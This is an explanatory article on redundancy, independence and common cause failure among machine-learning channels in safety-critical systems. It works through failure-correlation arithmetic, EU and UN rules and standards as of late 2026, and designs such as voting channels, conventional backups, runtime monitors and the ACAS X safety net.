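# Redundancy and independence requirements for AI in safety-critical systems

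## What redundancy and independence mean for an AI system

Redundancy, one of the oldest methods in safety engineering, means having more than one way to perform a function, so that a system can tolerate the loss of one. Airliners carry duplicate flight computers, and some nuclear reactors have two protection systems, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Redundancy works only to the extent that the duplicates fail at different times. When a single cause disables two of them, which engineers call a common cause failure, the second provides no protection.

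Machine learning makes common causes of failure harder to see. Two models trained on similar data, or adapted from the same base model, may make the same mistake on the same input even though they run on separate computers and look like separate products.

### An obstacle detector with two channels

A driverless vehicle that must stop for obstacles might use two neural networks to detect them. One looks for obstacles in camera images. The other looks for them in a three-dimensional cloud of points built by a lidar, which emits laser pulses and times their reflections. The two sensors have different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists dead pixels, lens damage and glare for cameras, and fading laser emitters, wear in the scanning mechanism and scattering in fog for lidars.

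A channel is one complete path from input to output. In this detector, each of the two channels consists of a sensor, a processor, a model and the answer "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Both are AI channels because their output depends on a machine-learning model. A channel that found obstacles with hand-written image processing would be a conventional channel.

A system with two channels must combine their outputs. For a driverless freight train, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does and signals an error if the channels disagree for long. Under this rule, a false alarm in one channel is enough to stop the train, but a collision requires both channels to miss the same obstacle.

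A system can have several sensors but only one channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the usual design of automated vehicles, in which software merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the world. The sensors' overlapping fields of view provide some redundancy, but because there is only one channel, mud on the camera lens can affect every step after the merge.

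Diversity means deliberate difference between channels. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) lists ways to achieve it in AI: different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors and AI technologies. The camera and lidar detector uses different sensors, but its training data may have very little diversity. If the developer trains both networks on the same recorded drives, and those drives contain no overturned lorries, neither network will have trained on an example of one.

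### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Safety engineers distinguish a fault from the errors and failures it can cause. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines a fault as an abnormal condition, an error as a wrong value, and a failure as the loss of the required function. For example, a cracked lens on a vehicle's camera is a fault, the distorted pixel values are an error, and it is a failure if the vehicle then fails to detect a pedestrian.

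IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded, as when a laser diode burns out. Manufacturers can assign a part a failure rate by observing many units of it. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a flawed specification, a design mistake or a programming bug. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes it. The boundary between the two categories is not perfectly clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, called the standard's wording incomplete and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

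Duplicating a component is a good defence against random hardware failure. If a lidar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning out in a given month, two identical lidars will rarely burn out in the same month unless something such as overheating affects both. Engineers account for such shared failures with the beta factor, the assumed fraction of one channel's hardware failures that also affect the other channel.

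A copy gives almost no protection against a systematic failure, because it contains the same flaw. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on redundant software, explains that if all copies receive the same demand, and the demand triggers a design fault, they all fail together. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an obstacle appearing on the track. Copies that receive slightly different inputs sometimes behave differently, so one may keep working when another fails. The review cites field records of one fault-tolerant computer line in which two loosely coupled copies of the same software tolerated 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures depended on a momentary state of the machine that the second copy did not share. In an experiment the review also cites, a program that had failed on one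 input received a slightly altered input, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault. This range is too wide to support a safety claim for copies in general.

### Why a trained model's errors are systematic

Developers report a model's quality as a percentage, which makes its errors look like random hardware failures, such as diodes burning out. But a model that no longer learns once in use is a fixed function. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, concludes that such a model is systematically right or systematically wrong on each input, because the same input always produces the same output. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces the errors to gaps in the training data or limits of the model's architecture. These leave an insufficiency in the model that stays hidden until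 a triggering input produces a wrong output.

The probability comes from the world that supplies the inputs. Pai defines a model's failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise. If a camera network misses every pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk and nothing else, and such pedestrians make up 1 in 100 demands, the network fails on 1% of demands. On a northern route in winter they might make up 5 in 100, and the failure probability would rise to 5% without any change in the network. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Burton adds that nobody knows P(x) exactly for a setting as complex as a public road, so every measured rate is an approximation.

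*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware reliability techniques do not apply to AI because software failures are systematic, and that measuring software as if it failed at random is infeasible and does not uncover the design flaws behind the failures. Littlewood and colleagues had argued that failure probabilities do apply to software. In their view, "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, and since nobody can predict which demand comes next, the sequence of failures is as uncertain as it is for hardware. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A failure rate from representative tests is a sound estimate of how often one AI channel fails, but it does not justify assuming that a second, similar channel would fail independently of the first, as a second diode might.

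### Design independence and statistical independence

"Independent" has two meanings in this field, and safety documents often slide from one to the other.

Design independence is the absence of shared causes or mutual influence that could make channels fail together. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand gives a strict version for layers of protection in industrial plants, where a layer counts as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common cause failure with the others. Engineers argue for design independence by pointing to how they built the system. For example, the two channels in the train detector of Gleirscher and colleagues use different cameras and separate processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and have no communication link between them.

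The failures of two channels are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail then equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies this equality as a test to programs written by language models.

Good design independence does not establish statistical independence. Gleirscher and colleagues concede that, even with the hardware separated in their design, bad weather can still corrupt both camera images, and the two image-processing methods might still judge images "in a similar way". They expect the sensors to detect the bad weather, and they call for a statistical test to rule out similar judgments by the two methods.

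The classic evidence comes from a 1986 experiment on ordinary software, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases each. Littlewood and colleagues recount that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for others. Groups of three versions with a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups were worse than some single versions.

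Using different types of sensor does not guarantee that two channels will fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that it helps considerably, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect camera and lidar differently. The camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to report ghosts, which are reflections from particles in the air. Based on the sensors alone, the two channels would seldom miss the same pedestrian. But a channel also includes the software that interprets the sensor's data, and that software can reintroduce a common weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar, which work on different physical principles. Their algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, which raises the chance that both miss it.

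### The joint failure probability

The joint failure probability is the probability that all channels fail on the same demand. For two channels, A and B, with failure probabilities pA and pB, it is

P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two channels' failures go together. It is zero if the failures are statistically independent, positive if the channels tend to fail on the same demands, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) uses this decomposition for a nuclear reactor's two-channel protection system. Knowing pA and pB is not enough to calculate the covariance, so analysts have to measure, bound or assume it.

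Suppose the camera channel and the lidar channel each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the lidar channel instead fails in 30% of the cases in which the camera channel fails, the joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 30 in 10,000. The covariance between the failures is 0.003 − 0.0001 = 0.0029, which accounts for nearly all of that probability.

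| Outcome | Independent failures | Lidar fails in 30% of camera failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels miss the obstacle | 1 | 30 |
| Only the camera channel misses it | 99 | 70 |
| Only the lidar channel misses it | 99 | 70 |
| Neither misses it | 9,801 | 9,830 |

Tested alone, each channel scores the same in both columns. The channels in the right-hand column disagree less often, 140 times instead of 198, so an engineer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the more dangerous pair.

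Small correlations matter more as the channels get better. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, rewrite the formula for two equally good networks, each with a small failure probability p, as approximately

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In the example above ρ is about 0.29. With p at 1 in 100, even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint failure probability. With p at 1 in 10,000, the same correlation makes it about a hundred times what independence would predict. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

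An entire safety case can depend on multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel of their train detector misses 4% of obstacles and that the channels fail independently, which gives a miss probability of 0.0016 for a two-channel module. They then combine three modules, also assumed to be independent. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the result is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, far below the tolerable 10⁻⁷. If the three modules always missed the same obstacles, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times the tolerable rate.

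### Assurance levels and the documents that set them

An assurance level is the rigour that a standard demands of a function or component, and it rises with the harm that a failure could do. Industry and rail use safety integrity levels (SIL), the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL). Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that under SIL and ASIL, random hardware failures in electronic components must meet numerical targets, while manufacturers control systematic failures through a rigorous development process and leave them out of the calculation. According to Pai, aviation guidance also deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software. An AI channel fits this division badly because its errors are systematic, but its developers know them mainly as a measured rate.

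Three kinds of document address what is required: binding law, standards and guidance. Binding law imposes duties on manufacturers or operators, and authorities can enforce it. Standards are technical rules written by expert committees, and they bind a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Guidance explains or recommends, and a developer may depart from it for good reasons. The ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety is guidance. It noted in 2024 that the mature functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI, and that some forbade its use.

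Most of these documents were developed for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line. Do they require evidence that two AI channels will not make the same mistake because they share data or a model, and what evidence would be enough?

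## Finding out which rules apply and how binding they are

The same two-channel obstacle detector falls under different rules in a warehouse truck, a car and an aircraft. To find the applicable rules, a developer or assessor needs to know what the product is, where the maker will sell it and when the first unit will reach the market. As of December 2026, the launch date matters a great deal because the European Union has postponed much of its AI law and several of the technical documents are still drafts.

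### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across many sectors. Article 15, which covers robustness, binds only high-risk systems, as the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the electricity supply. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body.

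The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An explanatory recital excludes systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance. A monitor that stops a machine when the main model errs meets the first criterion, and the main model itself may meet the second.

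Whether Article 15 applies directly depends on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as road vehicles, trains and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the sector's own laws will incorporate matching requirements over time. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under this route, Article 15 therefore does not directly bind the makers of driverless cars, trains, aircraft or factory robots.

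### What Article 15 permits and what it leaves out

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the official online text as it stood in spring 2026, providers "may" achieve this robustness with redundant technology, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The word "may" makes redundancy optional, so a provider that achieves robustness with a single channel does not break any rule.

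The article does not define redundancy or require redundant parts to be independent. It does not mention common causes of failure, shared training data or shared models. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies. Even a system with only one channel can have such a mechanism.

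Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity comes closest to addressing the problem of shared models. It requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against attackers who manipulate training data or pre-trained components. An attacker who corrupted a base model could disable both channels built on it, so this duty covers one way two AI channels might fail together. It covers only deliberate attacks. It does not apply if two networks miss overturned lorries because nobody recorded any for the training data.

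In early official guidance, redundancy means keeping a service running. The robustness guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends automatic copies of data and models, backup systems and servers in different places. In one of its examples, the provider of a police system that detects false complaints runs it in several data centres, so that a failure at one site does not interrupt the service. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but if the model misjudges a complaint, every copy will make the same mistake. The guideline also mentions correlation analysis as a way to reveal attacks or declining quality, but not as a way to test whether two channels fail together.

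### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For a system with two AI channels, neither the amended article nor its recital specifies whether retraining one of the two models is a significant change that would end the exemption.

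Even in Section A, Article 15 may not apply in full. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers the law gives it) to identify where a product law already provides equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit particular requirements of the AI Act, including those in Article 15. A medical device maker planning a launch in late 2028 will therefore have to check both Article 15 and the delegated acts.

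### The state of the harmonised standards

Article 15 sets no numerical target or test method. The EU leaves such details largely to harmonised standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

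The first of these standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to organise and check its work. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, says it takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Good quality management may help a company track where its training data came from, but EN 18286 is not a standard for designing redundant systems.

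Two other draft standards were out for public enquiry in May 2026. They are prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains the exceptional procedure that the two bodies adopted to speed up the work. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish it without the usual formal vote, and they address any comments in the next version. An expert who objected that a draft ignored shared training data might therefore have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

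### Machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in June 2023, covers products such as factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks. Its section on the reliability of control systems specifies the result and lets the maker choose the design. Faults in hardware or logic must not create hazards, and "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". The section does not mention redundancy, but on a strict reading it may demand more than Article 15. If a network's failure to recognise a kneeling worker counts as an error in the control system's logic, adding a second network with the same weakness does not meet the requirement, because the hazard remains. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible.

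Further duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for one year to demonstrate conformity if an authority asks. If the record includes each channel's output, an authority investigating an accident could check whether both channels missed the same person.

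A European Parliament summary lists machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need third-party assessment. It is less clear whether this category includes a frozen model, meaning one that stopped learning before it was sold. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model acquired its behaviour through learning. This is one company's interpretation, and that company's business is testing products. "Self-evolving" could equally describe a system that changes in use. The answer affects whether a third party must examine the manufacturer's argument that two frozen networks are independent.

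As part of the move to Section B, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards for a presumption of conformity.

### Automated driving

In Europe, a maker of road vehicles generally needs type approval, which is an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets the rules. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the driving system to diagnose its own faults. If a failure prevents the system from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place. The maker must also describe its fall-back strategy to the authority.

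The performance requirements in the original 2022 text do not call for a second channel or for independence between channels. They deal best with faults that the system can detect, such as a burnt-out lidar, which stops sending data so the vehicle can pull over. They deal less well with a network that misses a pedestrian, because it reports an empty road and the self-diagnosis finds nothing wrong. The rules also include a broader duty to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life, which an authority could use to ask whether two detectors share a weakness.

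Wider-reaching rules are coming. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement also accommodates countries with other systems, such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

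Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object.

Both instruments leave much for the maker to justify. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes session reports in which Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case (a type of assurance case) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, also stresses that the global regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. A maker that relies on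 two AI channels would have to argue in the safety case that they are independent, and the outcome would depend heavily on how closely the assessor questions that argument.

An assessor looking for specific duties on backup systems should start with the fallback requirements, which negotiators amended in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. National law may add to them. In the session reports, China's representative describes a national regulation that is based on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. The US representative announced plans to publish the draft for public comment, but publishing it creates no duty for manufacturers.

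### Aviation

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in aviation. This makes the requirements less binding than if they applied directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will provide the detail.

EASA (2026) lists its main documents in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, is guidance on AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. A proposed Issue 3 followed on 3 June 2026. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from 10 November 2025, goes further towards binding rules. It contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It does not yet bind anyone because it is a proposal for consultation.

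In the conference paper, EASA also suggests that AI-based tools may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose) if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". The paper does not define "independently", so it is unclear whether a second model trained on the same data could verify the outputs.

Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and example use cases is June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have them.

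### Functional-safety standards and AI guidance

The two main functional-safety standards predate most safety-critical uses of machine learning. The second edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, dates from 2010, and the second edition of ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles, dates from 2018. Committees were preparing third editions of both in 2025, so a safety case should record which edition it follows.

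Newer documents address AI directly, but they differ in how binding they are. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 report on functional safety and AI, contains no requirements, so a company can follow its advice but cannot claim to conform to it. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will consist of technical specifications, which can contain requirements. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, according to an ISO/IEC proposal for the second part. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

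In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, a format that lets a committee publish before it has agreed on a full international standard. Its scope includes systematic errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements as well as random hardware errors, so it includes the kind of mistake that two trained models might share. ISO already lists it for revision. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, sets out what a safety case should address.

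The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Sector | Legal force | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Binding law | In force, duties postponed | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery | Binding law | Adopted, AI requirements to follow | AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Binding for EU type approval | In force | 2022 |
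| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving | Binding where countries apply it | Open to objections | Until end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving | Basis for national rules | Approved by UN forum | June 2026 |
| EN 18286 | AI in any sector | Voluntary, presumption of conformity | Harmonised | 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 | AI in any sector | None while in draft | Sent out for enquiry | May 2026 |
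| IEC 61508 | Industry in general | Voluntary standard | Second edition, third in preparation in 2025 | 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Second edition, third in preparation in 2025 | 2018 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Published, due for revision | December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in any sector | Informative | Published | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in any sector | None while in draft | Part 3 at committee draft | April 2026 |
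| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Voluntary standard | Third edition | 2023 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed rules | Published for consultation | 10 November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Aviation | Guidance | Published | March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 3 | Aviation | Proposed guidance | Proposed | 3 June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | None while in draft | Draft | Target 31 December 2026 |

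### How a voluntary standard gains force

A supplier may have little choice about following a voluntary standard. A car maker can write ISO 26262 into a purchase contract, and a supplier that ignores it breaches the contract without breaking any law. Customers and insurers may also ask for a certificate from an independent body that has audited the product against a standard. The certificate covers only what the standard requires, so if the standard has no clause on shared training data, the certificate doesn't show that anyone checked for it.

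Type approval can give force to part of a standard without making it mandatory. If a remote operator is part of the safety concept, the EU rules for automated vehicles require a view of the passenger space, and they give cameras that meet one chapter of ISO 16505 as an example. A maker that chooses another solution must persuade the authority that it is good enough, so most makers have a reason to follow the example. The performance requirements in those rules give no such example for showing that two detectors are independent.

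A harmonised standard can also affect who checks the product. Some product laws in Section A let a maker who follows harmonised standards choose an assessment procedure that doesn't involve an outside body. The Omnibus recitals confirm that this option remains when the product contains a high-risk AI system. The maker may then be the only party to judge, before the product goes on sale, whether its two AI channels are independent.

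## Choosing between two AI channels, a conventional second channel and a monitor

The rules mostly leave the design to the maker, who has to decide what should back up the first network in an obstacle detector. The backup could be a copy of that network, a different network, a hand-written detector, or a monitor that stops the vehicle when the network errs. In its 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC considers a failure-tolerant architecture preferable to improving the AI alone. The report presents a conventional backup, a supervisor with limits, and voting between AI channels as alternatives, any one of which may be sufficient.

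### Four architectures

| Architecture | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of one model | Loss of a processor or power supply | Every error the model learned |
| Different AI channels with voting | Errors that only one channel makes | Errors from shared data, labels or base models |
| AI channel beside a conventional channel | Learned errors on inputs that the conventional method handles | Inputs that are hard for both, and flaws in a shared specification |
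| AI function bounded by a conventional monitor | Outputs or situations outside set limits | Wrong outputs inside the limits |

Identical copies take less work to develop because the developer trains and tests only one model. ISO/IEC reports that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to flipped bits in memory, so copies help less against these errors than one might expect. They help mainly by keeping the system running when one computer fails completely.

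With different AI channels, much depends on the voting rule. Suppose the channels err independently, and each misses 1 in 100 obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 stretches of clear road.

| The vehicle stops if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 199 |
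| Both of two channels | 199 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 3 |

A majority of three looks like the best compromise, but the figures assume that the networks fail independently. If all three were trained on the same recorded drives and miss the same 1 in 200 obstacles, the system will miss at least 50 obstacles in 10,000 under any of these rules.

ISO/IEC describes a version of this design in which developers train several models independently, so that the models are unlikely to err on the same test cases. Separate training does not guarantee this, since two teams can buy the same dataset. ISO/IEC also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. But a simulation covers only the situations its designers included. If both networks fail on overturned lorries and the designers left them out, the simulation would not reveal the shared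 failure.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes at least three networks. The networks should either use different inputs or differ in model, training data and development team, and each should switch itself off when it detects its own fault. The number three comes from ISO 26262, the car safety standard, which lets engineers disregard combinations of three or more independent hardware faults. The paper extends this reasoning to wrong outputs from networks, on the condition that the networks work independently, but for trained networks that independence needs to be proven.

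A conventional channel has no training data, so it cannot share the gaps in the network's training data. For example, a hand-written lidar routine could group neighbouring points and report any group taller than 30 centimetres in the vehicle's path. It would detect an overturned lorry without needing an example of one. It would miss a person lying flat on the road, and the network might too. Both channels could also share a flaw that comes from their specification. If the specification mentions only obstacles on the ground, neither team will design for a load hanging from a crane.

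### How a monitor works, step by step

A monitor checks for signs of danger and intervenes when it finds them, without repeating the network's task. The ISO/IEC report describes several techniques, which designers can combine.

An input monitor compares each input with the data used to train and test the network. It raises an alarm when an input is unfamiliar (out-of-distribution), because developers usually cannot verify how the network behaves on such inputs. For a network that processes images, simple limits such as a minimum brightness are unlikely to find gaps in the training data, so designers often use anomaly detectors, some of which are themselves trained models. An autoencoder, for instance, learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. Input checks do not help when the network errs on a familiar image.

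A monitor can check the network's output by comparing it with a known boundary or with the output of an alternative model. This can catch errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But if the boundary is too tight, the network can do little more than reproduce the limiter's behavior, and the maker loses the benefit of using AI. ISO/IEC cautions against relying on the network's own confidence score, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

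**Defining a safe envelope.** A fixed output limit is usually unsuitable for a system with momentum, because a vehicle does not stop at the moment someone commands it to brake. Control theory offers a better limit. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance needed to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time of the brakes and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. At half the speed it needs 15 metres. The safe envelope consists of all combinations of speed and distance in which the vehicle can still stop in time. If the brakes take over inside the envelope, the vehicle stays inside it, which mathematicians call an invariant set. A barrier function is a formula that marks the edge of such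 a set. Here it could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which must not fall below zero.

When the vehicle reaches the edge of its safe envelope, the monitor transfers control from the network to a conventional controller or triggers a fail-safe action such as cutting the power. The switch has to happen while the backup can still reach a safe state. ISO/IEC notes that safe envelopes are typically conservative, so the monitor will sometimes intervene when the network would have handled the situation safely.

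The ISO/IEC report allows the monitor to use AI if the developer considers how independent it is from the main system. The report does not specify how much independence is enough. One of its examples is a simpler second network trained on the main network's outputs and labelled data to predict how reliable those outputs are. If the labelled data contain no overturned lorries, the second network has no basis for predicting that the main network's output is unreliable when one appears.

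*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter in its worked example, which confines AI to a sensor and keeps it out of the guards, the parts that detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region. The guards need more assurance than the AI sensor, and adding AI to them could make their behaviour impossible to verify. The AI sensor is still part of the monitor, so even fully conventional guards can depend on AI for their information.

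### Runtime assurance and safety nets in aviation

In aviation, engineers call the monitor approach runtime assurance. The best-known version is ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones that contain software too complex to verify. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, explains how it works. A safety monitor checks the complex function, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if the complex function endangers the flight. The complex function may need less assurance if the monitor, switch and recovery function all have full assurance. According to the report, EASA has not recognised the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

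One of the report's examples is an aircraft that taxis along a runway centreline with the help of a neural network. The monitor can stop the aircraft in three situations:

- GPS and inertial sensors show that the aircraft has strayed too far.
- A conventional vision algorithm disagrees strongly with the network about where the centreline is.
- An autoencoder flags the camera images as unfamiliar. The system's designers do not trust this check enough to use it to enforce safety.

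Cima and colleagues accept this solution where it is possible, but they doubt that it works in general. Stopping is simple to control, yet a stationary aircraft on an active runway may be in more danger than a moving one. The monitor may also have to recognise hazards such as another aircraft entering the runway, which takes software as complex as the software it guards. In that case, they argue, engineers could build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the main function. The switch can also introduce hazards. They conclude that the network, together with its tracking software and input monitor, needs a high assurance level that a bounding system cannot reduce. Daedalean develops flight software based on neural networks, so it has an interest in the view that networks can be assured directly, but the objections about recovery and recognition hold regardless of that interest.

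A different kind of protection is possible when engineers already know the right answer for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated a table of the best advice for a grid of situations, but the table needs more memory than current aircraft computers have. A neural network can compress the table but gets some answers wrong. Christensen and colleagues tested the network on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever it was wrong. In use, the system checks these corrections first and runs the network only if there is no entry for the situation.

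For horizontal manoeuvres, the team trained 40 small networks, each covering 53,792 situations. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of these on average, so each needs about 190 corrections. With the corrections added, the system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs more corrections.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds a real encounter to the nearest one, and Christensen and colleagues do not prove that the advice is right for encounters between grid points. They also have not shown the memory saving at full scale. They compare the 4.76 mebibytes of their horizontal safety net with at least 4 gibibytes for ACAS X, but their version fixes both aircraft at one speed and covers far fewer situations. Its grid has about 2.2 million points, so a plain table with one byte of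 advice per point would need only about 2 mebibytes, less than the safety net uses.

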